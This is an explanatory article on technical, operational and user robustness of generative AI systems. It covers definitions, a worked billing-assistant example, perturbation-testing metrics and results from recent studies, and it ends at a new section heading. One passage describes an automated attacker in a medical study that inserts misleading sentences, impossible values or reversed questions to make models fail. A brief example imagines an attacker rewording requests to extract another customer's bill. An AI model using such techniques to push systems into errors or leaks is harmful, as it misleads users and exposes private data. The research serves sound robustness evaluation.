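# Technical, operational and user robustness in generative AI

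## What are technical, operational and user robustness?

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing as required when specified conditions vary. For a generative AI system, which produces text, images, audio or code on request, these conditions vary in unusually many ways. People word the same request differently, the documents the system relies on go out of date, suppliers replace one model version with another, and users leave details out of their questions or misread the replies.

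A generative AI system includes a model, the service built around it, and the people who ask it questions, read its answers and act on them. The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The service includes the serving stack, which is the hardware and software that run the model and deliver its answers, and any databases, search indexes and other programs the operator has connected to it. Technical robustness concerns the model's outputs, operational robustness concerns the deployed service, and user robustness concerns the people who try to get a right result from it. These are working definitions based on the nearest published terms, because no published source appears to set out exactly these three under these names.

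### What a robustness claim has to state

A usable claim that a system is robust names the function the system must keep, the disturbance (any change in conditions against which someone claims robustness), and the acceptable loss of performance. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) gives an example from automated driving: the accuracy of object detection stays high, say over 90%, in all weather conditions. Here the function is object detection, the disturbance is weather, and the acceptable loss is the difference between fair-weather accuracy and 90%. Without these details, a claim of robustness is either too vague or too broad. The paper also cites a definition from the international standard ISO 24029, under which a robust AI system maintains its level of performance under any circumstances. Nobody can test that, because nobody can list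 all the circumstances.

Let Q(c) be the measured performance under conditions c, c₀ the ordinary conditions, D the set of disturbances and ε the acceptable loss. The robustness claim is that Q(c) ≥ Q(c₀) − ε for every c in D. This is a worst-case claim, and replacing "for every c in D" with "on average over D" makes it much weaker. Suppose an assistant answers 96% of questions correctly in their original wording and in each of nine styles of rewording, but 70% in a tenth style. Its average over the ten styles is 93.4%, a loss of 2.6 percentage points, while its worst-case loss is 26 points. If ε is 5 points, the assistant meets the average criterion but fails the worst-case criterion by 21 points.

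The strength of a disturbance matters as much as its type. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) discusses published results on an early version of GPT-4. Testers placed email addresses in the model's context and measured how often it disclosed them. The rate was 0% with no example of disclosure in the prompt, 51% after one example and 84% after three. A tester who tried only the mildest condition would have called the model robust, and reporting only the average, 45%, would have hidden the differences between conditions. The model is several generations old, so the figures illustrate how to read a result but don't show how current systems behave.

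Incomplete robustness claims are common, at least in medicine. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025), Xian, Baker and colleagues argue that a robustness specification must identify the mechanism that degrades performance and the performance measure to protect. They examined more than 50 biomedical models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence, for 33.3%, was consistent performance across several datasets. They object that the relationship between the datasets is generally unknown, which in effect leaves the disturbance unspecified. Developers had tested only 5.9% of the models on deliberately shifted data and 9.8% on data from external sites.

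### Reliability, safety and security

People most often confuse robustness with reliability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines both terms, using definitions from an ISO/IEC vocabulary. A reliable item performs as required, without failure, over a given time interval and under given conditions. A robust system maintains its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. When people use a system one request at a time, it is often better to measure reliability over a number of uses than over a number of hours. Engineers call each use a demand, which could be one question or one whole support conversation.

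Reliability is how long a system runs without failing under fixed conditions, while robustness is how well it maintains its performance when conditions change. A system can have either without the other. An assistant that answers 70% of questions correctly, however customers phrase them, is robust to rewording but unreliable. Another assistant may work for a year on English questions about one tariff, then fail at its first message in Spanish. It is reliable under the conditions it has met but not robust to a change of language. How often either assistant fails also depends on its operational profile, the probability distribution of demands and conditions it meets in actual use.

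*Foundational Design Principles and Patterns for Building Robust and Adaptive GenAI-Native Systems* (Vandeputte, 2025) instead treats robustness as one part of reliability, alongside resilience and fault tolerance. Robustness here means handling unexpected inputs and stresses, resilience means recovering from disruption, and fault tolerance means continuing to function when components fail. This grouping may be convenient for designers, because the same engineering team often looks after all three. It is less helpful for testing, because it allows a single reliability figure to cover both failures under ordinary conditions and failures that appear only when conditions change.

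Safety concerns a system's consequences, and NIST requires that these not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. An assistant that recommends the same dangerous dose however the question is worded is stable but unsafe, whereas one that shuts down at the first odd input may be safe but is not robust. The two ideas overlap in one respect, since NIST also wants a robust system to limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Eticas, separate performing correctly from failing safely because auditors need different methods for each.

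Security deals with people who want to make a system fail or get something out of it. NIST's 2023 framework describes a secure system as one that preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability through protections against unauthorized access and use. NIST is revising the framework, so this wording may change. The Eticas auditors classify intentional attacks under security and unintentional failures under reliability, because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, as the dispute over the word "operational" will show.

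### The three kinds defined

The three kinds of robustness differ in what a tester examines, what varies, and what counts as a failure. Each kind needs a different oracle, which is a procedure for deciding whether an outcome is a failure.

| Kind | Object of the test | What varies | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | The model's outputs, with the service held constant | Inputs, wording, context, random sampling | A wrong output, although the request and the supplied documents still determine the right one |
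| Operational | The deployed service from end to end | Load, faults, stale data, updates, failures of connected components | A late, missing or wrong result on a demand that the service handles correctly without the disturbance |
| User | Different people working with the system | How completely they ask, how they read the reply, how far they trust it | A person who does not reach the right result, or who acts on advice that does not fit the case |

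A system can have one of these three kinds of robustness and lack another. Suppose, for example, that a telephone company runs a billing-support assistant that searches the company's policy pages and uses them to answer customers. Under the policy in force in May, the company refunds a late-payment fee if the customer asks within 30 days of the bill.

On the twentieth day a customer asks, "Can I get the late fee on this bill refunded?" The assistant correctly answers yes. Another customer in the same position writes, "you charged me for paying late, do I get that back", and the assistant answers no. The policy, the retrieved page and the software are the same in both cases. Only the wording differs, so this is a failure of technical robustness.

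On 1 June the company shortens the period to 14 days and publishes a new page. An update to the search index that week restores an older copy, so the assistant keeps retrieving the May policy. A customer who asks on the twentieth day is now wrongly told yes, however they word the question. This is a failure of operational robustness, since the index supplied the wrong page and the model summarised it accurately. A tester who supplies the current page and tries a hundred rewordings will find nothing wrong with the model.

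The company then repairs the index. But the refund applies only to customers who pay monthly. A customer with an annual contract asks about the late fee on the tenth day without mentioning the contract. The assistant retrieves the current page and replies that customers on monthly plans can have the fee refunded within 14 days. The customer overlooks the words about monthly plans, pays the bill expecting a refund, and never receives one. The reply was true, on time and drawn from the right document, so this is a failure of user robustness.

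The system's design also contributed to that last failure. Customers do not know which facts decide their case, which is often why they ask. A different design could look up the contract or ask for it before answering. User robustness therefore depends on both the system and its users, and a designer can improve it without retraining the model or the users.

Misplaced trust belongs under the same heading and takes two forms. Over-reliance is following the system's advice when it is wrong, as when a customer waits until day 20 because of the outdated page. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. For example, a customer whom the assistant misled in June may ignore a correct deadline in July and still lose the money.

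### The nearest published divisions

The closest match is the Eticas taxonomy, which is based on audits of more than fifty AI systems. Within its reliability category, Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate "Output Integrity and Robustness", which covers accuracy, consistency and alignment with expected behaviour, from "Operational Resilience", which covers recovery, graceful degradation and maintained function after disruption. These correspond fairly well to technical and operational robustness. Over-reliance is in a separate category on the relationship between people and AI, along with automation bias, deskilling and the loss of meaningful human control. An omitted fact, as in the billing case, fits none of those descriptions well. The taxonomy is also one firm's product, and the firm marks both operational resilience and the human-relationship category as "emerging", meaning that their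 definitions and tests do not yet meet its standard for publication.

Two international software standards published in November 2023 distinguish product quality from quality in use. ISO/IEC 25010, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), defines product quality and for the first time lists safety as a separate characteristic. ISO/IEC 25019, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), defines quality in use, the effects that people experience when they use a system in a specified context. According to *ISO/IEC 25019*, a summary by the software-architecture project arc42, quality in use has three characteristics: benefit, freedom from risk, and acceptability to the people concerned. Benefit includes usability, the extent to which specified users achieve specified goals.

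Technical robustness belongs on the product side of that line and user robustness on the side of use. Operational robustness doesn't fit within a single model. Much of it concerns the product, but the same family of standards has separate models for the quality of IT services and of data. In the 2023 edition, ISO/IEC dropped "context coverage" as a characteristic of quality in use and made the context of use a precondition, so the evaluator has to specify the context again if it changes. Quality in use therefore describes how well a system serves people in one stated context. User robustness means that this quality survives when the people and their habits change, so a single measurement of quality in use cannot establish it. ISO/IEC 25059 extends the family to AI systems, and a draft second edition is before ISO/IEC's members.

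A third division comes from safety research. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes evaluating a system at three layers. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical components, such as training data, filters and outputs. The human-interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including whether it performs its intended function at the point of use and for which groups. The systemic layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. The paper uses misinformation as an example. A capability test can show that a model tends to produce false statements, but whether anyone believes them depends on who uses the system and how the application labels its content.

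Capability tests and human-interaction tests correspond to technical and user robustness, respectively. Operational robustness is harder to place, because Weidinger and colleagues define an AI system as a model, possibly with fine-tuning and filters, that is ready for integration into a product. The stale billing page arises after that integration. Tests at the human-interaction layer would show that customers get wrong answers, but it would take another kind of test to trace the fault to the search index. The systemic layer extends well beyond what robustness ordinarily covers. Weidinger and colleagues describe the boundaries between their layers as gradual and note that one method can serve two layers. For example, an adversarial test measures a capability, and the tester's experience of it shows how much effort misuse takes.

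NIST (2025) instead widens one term. Its definition of "contextual robustness" for ARIA, a pilot evaluation of generative AI applications, starts from the ordinary definition of robustness and explicitly counts real-world contexts and users' expectations among the circumstances that may vary. This means nobody can claim contextual robustness from a set of prompts alone, but the term does not separate the causes of failure. All three billing failures reduce contextual robustness, and the company would still have to find out whether to change the model, the index or the conversation.

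### A rival meaning of "operational robustness"

Some of the machine-learning literature uses "operational robustness" differently. Paul and colleagues divide robustness by intent. Adversarial robustness is resistance to an attacker who tries to force incorrect outputs. Operational robustness is a model's ability to maintain its performance when conditions vary naturally, as when a car drives in rain, snow or fog. They study whether a programmer who replaces one word in a request with a synonym will get a different program. They call this operational robustness, but it is technical robustness under the definitions above.

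Other authors call the same idea "natural robustness". Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) reviewed hundreds of papers in *A.I. Robustness*, judged that the notion of robustness was ill-defined across them, and identified two main branches, adversarial and natural. Xian and colleagues also use the term "natural robustness". Since that term is available and descriptive, little is lost by keeping "operational" for the service in operation. A reader who finds "operationally robust" in a paper or a sales document needs to check which meaning is intended, because evidence for one may not apply to the other. The two usages sort the billing assistant's cases as follows.

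| Case | Division by intent | Division by what varies |
|---|---|---|
| A customer rewords a question and the answer changes | Operational | Technical |
| A customer leaves out the type of contract | Operational, as natural variation in the input | User |
| An update brings back an old policy page | Neither, if the model handles the page correctly | Operational |
| A server fault delays every reply | Neither, since the model's behaviour is unchanged | Operational |
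| An attacker rewords a request until the assistant reveals another customer's bill | Adversarial | Technical, and also a matter of security |

The rows on the old policy page and the server fault are the ones that matter in practice. A supplier could test thousands of natural rewordings and report excellent operational robustness, as Paul and colleagues define it, without any evidence of how the system handles updates or outages.

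Intent still matters because it can guide the choice of perturbations, the disturbances that a tester makes on purpose, for any of the three kinds of robustness. Honest customers are not trying to make the model fail, so its average performance over their messages is informative. A persistent attacker keeps searching for one message that works, so only the worst case counts. Intent is not always easy to establish. Xian and colleagues point out that accidentally deleted text or a carelessly cropped image can alter a model's behaviour just as an attack would.

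### Borderline cases

Real specifications mix technical, operational and user robustness. Xian and colleagues sketch one for a pharmacy chatbot that handles requests for over-the-counter medicines. It lists typing errors and paraphrases, partly missing patient information, stock availability, drug interactions, off-topic requests and conversations of up to 12 turns. This is a sensible list of what to test, but to interpret a failure on any item, someone has to decide which kind of robustness the item tests.

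One workable way to classify a failure is to compare it with the most similar case in which the system succeeds. If the service has changed between the two, through a new version, heavier load, older data or a broken connection, the failure is operational. If only the message differs, the failure is technical when a careful reader with the same documents could still work out what the person needed. It is a failure of user robustness when the decisive information is missing or false, or when the reply was right but the person misread or distrusted it.

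Errors in typed input can involve any of the three kinds of robustness. The request "Refnud my late fee" is still clear, so a wrong answer to it is a technical failure. A customer who types the wrong digit in an account number has sent a well-formed request about somebody else's bill. This is a user robustness problem, and making the model more stable won't fix it; the system needs to ask the customer to confirm the name on the account. If the customer typed the number correctly but the web form cut off its last digit, the failure is operational. When the pharmacy's chatbot recommends a sold-out medicine, the failure is operational if the inventory feed stopped overnight, and technical if the chatbot received the correct stock level but disregarded it for some wordings of the request.

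If a question succeeded before the model was replaced and fails afterwards, the failure is operational under the rule, even though the change in outputs makes it look technical. The new model's sensitivity to wording is a technical matter, and the operator has to test it again.

Missing information is a harder case. A tester can give a model incomplete questions and count how often it asks for the missing fact, without involving users. This is a useful technical test, but it doesn't measure user robustness, which depends on whether people understand the follow-up question, know the answer and act correctly on the final reply.

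Some incidents contain two failures. When a rewording produces a wrong answer and the customer follows it, the wrong answer is a technical failure and the misplaced trust is over-reliance. The rule classifies individual failures, so an investigator should record both. Sometimes the investigator finds no nearby success because the assistant gets a certain type of bill wrong in every wording, on every version and for every customer. The system lacks the capability, so there is no performance for a disturbance to reduce. Calling the fault a lack of robustness would send its developers looking for a variation that does not exist.

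## How is technical robustness tested?

A perturbation test measures technical robustness by putting the same request to a model in several forms and comparing the answers. The tester chooses the requests, writes variants of each, checks that every variant has a known right answer, runs each variant several times, scores the replies, and reports the spread of the scores as well as the average. The tester keeps the model version, the supplied documents and the service the same, so a change in the answers points to the input or to the model's random sampling.

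### Choosing questions and disturbances

Most of the questions should be ones the model can answer in their ordinary form, so that its performance has room to fall. If testers keep only the questions it got right at the first attempt, some of those answers will have been lucky, and a few will be wrong at the second attempt even with the same wording. Testers who select questions this way need a control, in which the model gets the original wording again as often as it gets the variants.

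The number of different questions usually matters more than the number of variants. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of a score on 100 questions is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Fifty rewordings of each question may not reduce the standard error much, because a model that has not learned the refund rule will probably fail on all fifty.

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) surveys the ways inputs vary. The table applies the main ones to the telephone company's billing assistant. Ten days after the bill, a customer on a monthly plan asks whether the company will refund a late fee. The policy page allows refunds within 14 days, so the answer is yes.

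| Disturbance | Variant of the refund question | What the tester has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "My monthly-plan bill came ten days ago. Will you give back the late charge?" | The plan, the fee and the number of days are all still there |
| Formatting | The same facts as a list, or the policy page as plain text instead of a table | No line or table row has dropped out |
| Typing errors | "mnthly plan, bill 10 days ago, late fee refnd?" | The errors have not altered a number |
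| Language | The question in Spanish | The translation keeps the terms on which the policy depends |
| Irrelevant context | An added sentence about a brother's broken phone | The addition has no bearing on the refund |
| Unfamiliar data | A question about a new tariff that appears only on the supplied page | The page settles the answer |
| Adversarial input | A message that someone designed to push the model into an error | A careful reader could still work out the right answer |

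According to Kumar and Mishra, models are sensitive to rewording because they fit too closely to the instruction formats in their training data or rely on superficial cues in the prompt. They also distinguish two kinds of change that make data unfamiliar. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that connects them to the right answer does not, as when customers start asking about a new tariff. In a concept shift, the rule itself changes, as when the refund period falls from 30 days to 14. A tester can then supply the new policy page and check whether the model follows it or an older rule from its training.

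### Making variants that keep the right answer

Researchers often use a language model to write the variants. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write five variants of each task in the style of people typing quickly, with lower-case letters, abbreviations, sentence fragments, asides and small typing errors. For tasks that involve a conversation with a simulated customer, they also gave the simulator a style to use in its later messages, because otherwise the test would change only the opening request.

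Automatic rewording can lose a fact. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, which uses a stronger rewording setting than their main results, a customer wants to book a flight with three checked bags. A reworded version mentions three bags in total but does not say that they are checked, so an agent could reasonably ask about them or book no checked bags.

Rewording can also make a question easier. Another of their examples is a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One variant names both France and Paris, so the model no longer has to work out the city, although the right answer is the same. If enough variants give such help, a model's average score can rise under "disturbance" or fail to show a real loss.

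The safest check is to have a person answer the variant without seeing the original, then compare that answer with the answer key. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) had two board-certified physicians review 100 altered exam questions from each of three methods. The physicians judged 97% valid where the change inserted a physiologically impossible value, 96% where it reversed the question, and 86% where it added more answer options. If the answer key is wrong for the remaining 14% of questions with added options, a model that makes no mistakes will seem to fail on up to 14 in every 100.

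Some tests edit a question so that its correct answer changes. For example, a question that asks for the best treatment may be changed to ask which options are not the best, so a model that repeats its earlier choice is wrong. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes such cases in its formal definition of robustness, which has separate terms for performance, consistency, and inputs whose correct output has changed. A model can fail these tests by missing a change that matters, or fail tests that preserve the answer by reacting to a change it should ignore, so developers need a separate failure rate for each kind of test to know which fault to fix.

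### Repeating each run

A language model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable words. If testers run each version of a prompt only once, they can't tell whether a changed answer came from the rewording or from chance. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word, but small variations in the software and hardware running the model can still change the output.

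Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but kept the providers' default settings for reasoning models, whose temperature could not be changed. They warn that testing at zero may overstate the reliability of agents that people run at higher temperatures for the best accuracy.

They then calculated outcome consistency, which measures how far repeated runs of a task agree on success or failure. If p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task t, and there are T tasks, then

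C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Five runs are enough to compare agents but give only a rough score for any single task. An agent whose success depends on a fair coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five tosses cannot split evenly and sometimes split four to one or five to zero.

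Two other common measures use the same runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. For an agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works, while pass^k suits the telephone company, whose customers each get one attempt and expect the same answer as their neighbours.

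Repeated runs also provide a baseline for measuring the effect of rewording a question. If asking the original question again changes 6% of the answers and paraphrasing it changes 7%, the test has shown almost no sensitivity to wording.

### Calculating the scores

Suppose a test has n questions, each in m wordings. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of runs in which the model answers question i correctly in wording j, where j = 0 is the original, or clean, wording.

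| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | A₀ = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ₀ | Accuracy on the original wording |
| Average over variants | A_avg = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ | Accuracy if every variant counts equally |
| Worst wording | A_word = minⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢⱼ | Accuracy in the style that gives the lowest score |
| Worst case per question | A_ques = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ pᵢⱼ | Accuracy if each question counts only at its worst wording |
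| Loss | L = A₀ − A | The drop from the clean score, for any of the three scores above |

The worst-case score per question counts only the questions a model answers correctly in every wording. It can never exceed the score for the worst wording, which can never exceed the average across wordings. The differences can be large. Suppose a model answers 100 questions once in each of five wordings and scores 90% in every one. The average and the score for the worst wording are then both 90%, but the worst-case score per question could be anywhere from 50%, if the model misses different questions in each wording, to 90%, if it misses the same ones each time.

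If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly under each of five wordings, the share it answers correctly under all five depends on which questions it gets wrong. The share is 90% if the same ten questions fail every time. It is 50% if a different ten fail under each wording, since 50 questions then have one failure each. If errors are independent across wordings, the share is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from one accuracy figure for each wording, so the tester also has to publish the results for each question.

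Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio instead of a difference. They define prompt robustness as accuracy on paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. This makes strong and weak agents easier to compare, but gains and losses can cancel out. For example, the ratio is still 1 if a rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

The same counts can be used to estimate the uncertainty in a loss of accuracy. Suppose rewording 200 questions turns 18 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. The net loss is 10 correct answers, or 5 percentage points. Its standard error is √(26 − 10²/200)/200, about 2.5 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 10 points. The 26 changed results are good evidence that rewording affects the answers, but the evidence that it lowers accuracy is weak.

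Another kind of test measures how large a change has to be before the model fails. Paul and colleagues generate variants of a programming task's description and test them in order of distance from the original, starting with the nearest and stopping at the first failure. If the variants at distances 1 and 2 pass and the one at distance 3 fails, the largest safe distance is 2 and the smallest distance to failure is 3. Wordings are discrete, so there may be no variant to test between these two distances. The researchers therefore report the average of each over all the tasks. The results depend on how the tester measures distance, because a small change in wording can be a large change in meaning, as when "annual" replaces "monthly" in a billing question.

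### Weighting variants by how people write

An equal average treats a wording that one customer in a thousand would use as if it were as common as any other, and a worst-case score can depend entirely on that wording. Local probabilistic robustness instead weights each variant by how often people produce it. For question i, let wᵢ(v) be the share of people who would express it as v, with the shares adding up to 1, and let pᵢ(v) be the model's chance of answering v correctly. Then

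LPRᵢ = Σᵥ wᵢ(v) pᵢ(v).

Local robustness is the probability that the model answers a given question correctly when a user words it in their own way. It is local because it covers only the variants of that one question. A later calculation has to account for how often the question comes up.

Suppose a model answers correctly 98% of the time when customers write full sentences, 90% when they write in abbreviations and 40% when they dictate by voice. If 60% of customers write full sentences, 35% write in abbreviations and 5% dictate, the local probabilistic robustness is 0.60 × 98% + 0.35 × 90% + 0.05 × 40%, which is 92.3%. The equal average of the three styles is 76%, and the worst style, dictation, scores 40%. A manager who wants to know how many customers will get a wrong answer needs the weighted figure, while a manager responsible for blind customers, who may depend on dictation, needs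 the dictation score.

The weights are hard to estimate. They can come from logs of real messages, but if the system handles dictation badly, people who dictate may have stopped using it, and the logs would then undercount them. If the true shares were 50%, 25% and 25%, the same model would score 81.5%. Variants written by a language model can't replace logs, because how often a style appears in generated text doesn't show how often customers use it.

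### What tests of recent agents found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model worked as an agent, a program that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service and checks whether the agent has left the booking database in the right state. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

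Outcome consistency was low for every model: agents that could complete a task often failed when they repeated it under the same conditions. The newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Agents took similar types of action in each run but in different orders. They also used very different amounts of computing for the same task, especially on GAIA. An operator would find it hard to predict costs or audit the steps.

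The effect of rewording depended on the benchmark. On τ-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy when the customer typed casually, but on GAIA similar rewording caused pronounced drops for several models. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom each task allows. An airline agent has a small set of valid actions, so it often makes the same booking even if it slightly misreads the request. An agent on the open web may run a different search and compound the error at each step.

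Changes in the format of data and tools did far less harm. The researchers renamed fields, changed 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM, and wrapped tool responses in an extra layer of structure, and most models scored close to the maximum. The researchers caution that they tested only some of the changes a deployed agent encounters. Still, an agent can be robust to the format of its data but sensitive to the style of its instructions, so a test of one is poor evidence about the other.

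Task difficulty does not seem to explain these agents' losses either. Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relation between robustness and GAIA's three difficulty levels. But Paul and colleagues, who tested four much older models on programming, found lower robustness on more complex tasks and on topics such as multi-threading. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so developers have to check the relation for their own application.

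Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. The overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Small differences between models on τ-bench mean little, because with 26 tasks, each task is worth almost 4 percentage points in a single run.

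### An adaptive search for failures in medicine

Developers can train models on fixed variants, which makes them a weaker test. Pan and colleagues avoided this by generating new variants during the test. They tested 16 models, most in versions from August 2024 to June 2025, on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The median score on the unmodified questions was 86%. When the researchers told the models that more than one option could be correct, instead of just one, the median fell to 80%, but the scores of three models (Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3) fell by more than 35%.

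For each model they took 100 questions that it had first answered correctly and passed them to an automated attacker with six tools. The attacker could:

- replace the correct option with a statement such as "none of the options are correct";
- reverse the question;
- add plausible wrong options;
- insert an irrelevant story;
- insert sentences that make a wrong answer seem common, customary or legally safer;
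- change a measurement to an impossible value, with a new option for pointing this out.

After each reply, the attacker chose another tool or a combination of tools, stopping when the model gave a wrong answer or after five rounds.

The median failure rate was 94%. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions. Reversing the question was the most effective single tool, with an average failure rate of 60%.

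Users would encounter far lower failure rates than these, because the search counts the worst result of several attempts. If each attempt independently caused an error on 40% of questions, five attempts would cause at least one error on 92% of them. Several of the tools also change the correct answer, so many of the failures show that a model missed a relevant change. Doctors seldom ask which treatments are not the best, but a model that understood the case should be able to answer.

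Pan and colleagues also tested whether the failures were limited to exam questions. They used 192 cases from HealthBench, a collection of open-ended health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The best model, o3, scored only 42% before any messages were altered. For each of the six best models, the attacker picked a criterion the model had met, such as referring the patient to an emergency department, and rewrote the user's message once to make the model miss it. The attacker used only the irrelevant story, the misleading suggestion and the impossible value. The six models then failed on 76% of cases on average, and each failed on more than 70%.

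This is the stronger evidence of the two because the attacker had only one attempt. However, the attacker was a program that had information about what the model had got right and used it to target the attack, so the result does not estimate an ordinary error rate. The differences between the six models were consistent with chance (P = 0.43), so o3's lead on the undisturbed cases gave it no measurable advantage under attack.

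The small losses on τ-bench are compatible with the results of Pan and colleagues because the two studies used different methods. Rabanser and colleagues applied a fixed set of casual rewordings, while Pan and colleagues' medical study kept searching for whatever would make a model fail. A developer can learn from both at little expense. Pan and colleagues put the cost of testing 100 exam questions at about 8 to 12 US dollars, so a developer can afford to repeat the test with fresh variants after each change of model.

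### Does rigid scoring create the sensitivity?

Sclar and others (2023) and several later groups reported that the scores and rankings of language models depend heavily on prompt format. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe four open models whose ranking on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, reversed completely when the answer options were labeled with numbers instead of letters. They argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. A model may answer correctly in every format, but a scoring program that accepts only the letter B will mark "(2)" or a full sentence as wrong.

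To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates changed the instructions and the answer format but not the content of the questions. The researchers scored most of the results in two ways. One used rigid methods, which either extracted an answer by fixed rules or compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed options. In the other, a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the reply had the same meaning as the correct answer.

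On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. The models' rankings were also more consistent across templates under the judge. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the four open models, it averaged 0.30 under rigid scoring and 0.92 under the judge.

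The judge does not always have to be a language model. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the fixed rules recognised equivalent expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 with either method. The problem was rules that could not recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

A judge can also add variation. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers on ARC-Challenge varied four times as much across templates when Gemini judged them itself as when GPT-4o-mini did. The accuracy of the other six models varied by similar amounts under either judge. A tester who relies on a judge should therefore try a second one and have people mark a sample. Pan and colleagues did so for HealthBench, where their judge agreed with physicians on 189 of 197 items.

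The objection explains much of the older evidence, particularly the large differences between formats, but not all of it. Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers, generated without random sampling, to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness still depended on the template for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Average scores can stay steady despite these changes, because switching templates can make one answer wrong and another right.

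Hua and colleagues interpret the 73% as a sign that templates have minimal impact, which is reasonable for ranking models. But for a customer with one question, a one-in-four chance that the instructions around it could decide the answer is hard to call minimal, although the chance would probably be lower for questions that are easier for the model. Some instability in the rankings also remained under the judge: on GPQA-Diamond, the correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

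The same objection partly applies to the agent results. τ-bench scores agents on the state of a database, so their phrasing cannot lower the score, and rewording caused only small losses there for most leading models. The drops were larger on GAIA, which requires an exact match with the correct answer, apart from some allowance for formatting. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom the tasks allow. They may be right, but a casually worded question could also lead to a casually worded answer, which an exact match would reject. Having people or a judge mark the GAIA answers again would show how much of the drop is due to wrong answers.

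The low outcome consistency is harder to explain away because it also appears on τ-bench, where wording does not affect the score and the task is the same in every run.

### Why a model can be consistently wrong

A model can be consistent without being correct, because consistency tests only compare its answers with one another. The formula for outcome consistency gives an agent that fails a task five times out of five the same perfect score as one that succeeds every time. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models became more consistent on the hardest GAIA tasks, probably because they failed them every time. The distance test of Paul and colleagues has a similar limit. It counts a failure when the output for a reworded prompt differs enough from the output for the original, so a program that was wrong to begin with passes if it stays wrong in the same way.

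Stable errors often come from a shortcut that the model learned in training. Kumar and Mishra give the example of models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "no" and "never" often appeared with contradictions in the training data, so the models learned to rely on them. A paraphrase that keeps the word "never" will produce the same wrong verdict, so rewording exposes the shortcut only when it removes that word.

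Taking a majority vote over several runs makes such errors more common. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 30% of the time, a vote over five independent runs is right only 16% of the time. Accuracy falls even though outcome consistency over many trials rises from 0.16 to about 0.45.

An assistant can answer every paraphrase of a question correctly while applying the wrong rule. Suppose the billing assistant ignores the shorter refund limit on the supplied policy page and applies the old 30-day limit. A tester who asks about day 10 in a hundred wordings will get a hundred correct answers, because both rules allow a refund on that day. The error appears only when the tester changes day 10 to day 20, which the current policy excludes, and the assistant still approves the refund.

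## Why can a robust model fail in operation, and how is that tested?

A language model can pass every test that rewords its questions and still give customers wrong answers once a company deploys it. Other software selects the model and documents used for each question and processes the reply, and a fault in any of these steps can cause a bad result. Tests of operational robustness therefore run the whole service and disturb it, for example by overloading it, breaking a component or replacing a version.

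### The path of one request

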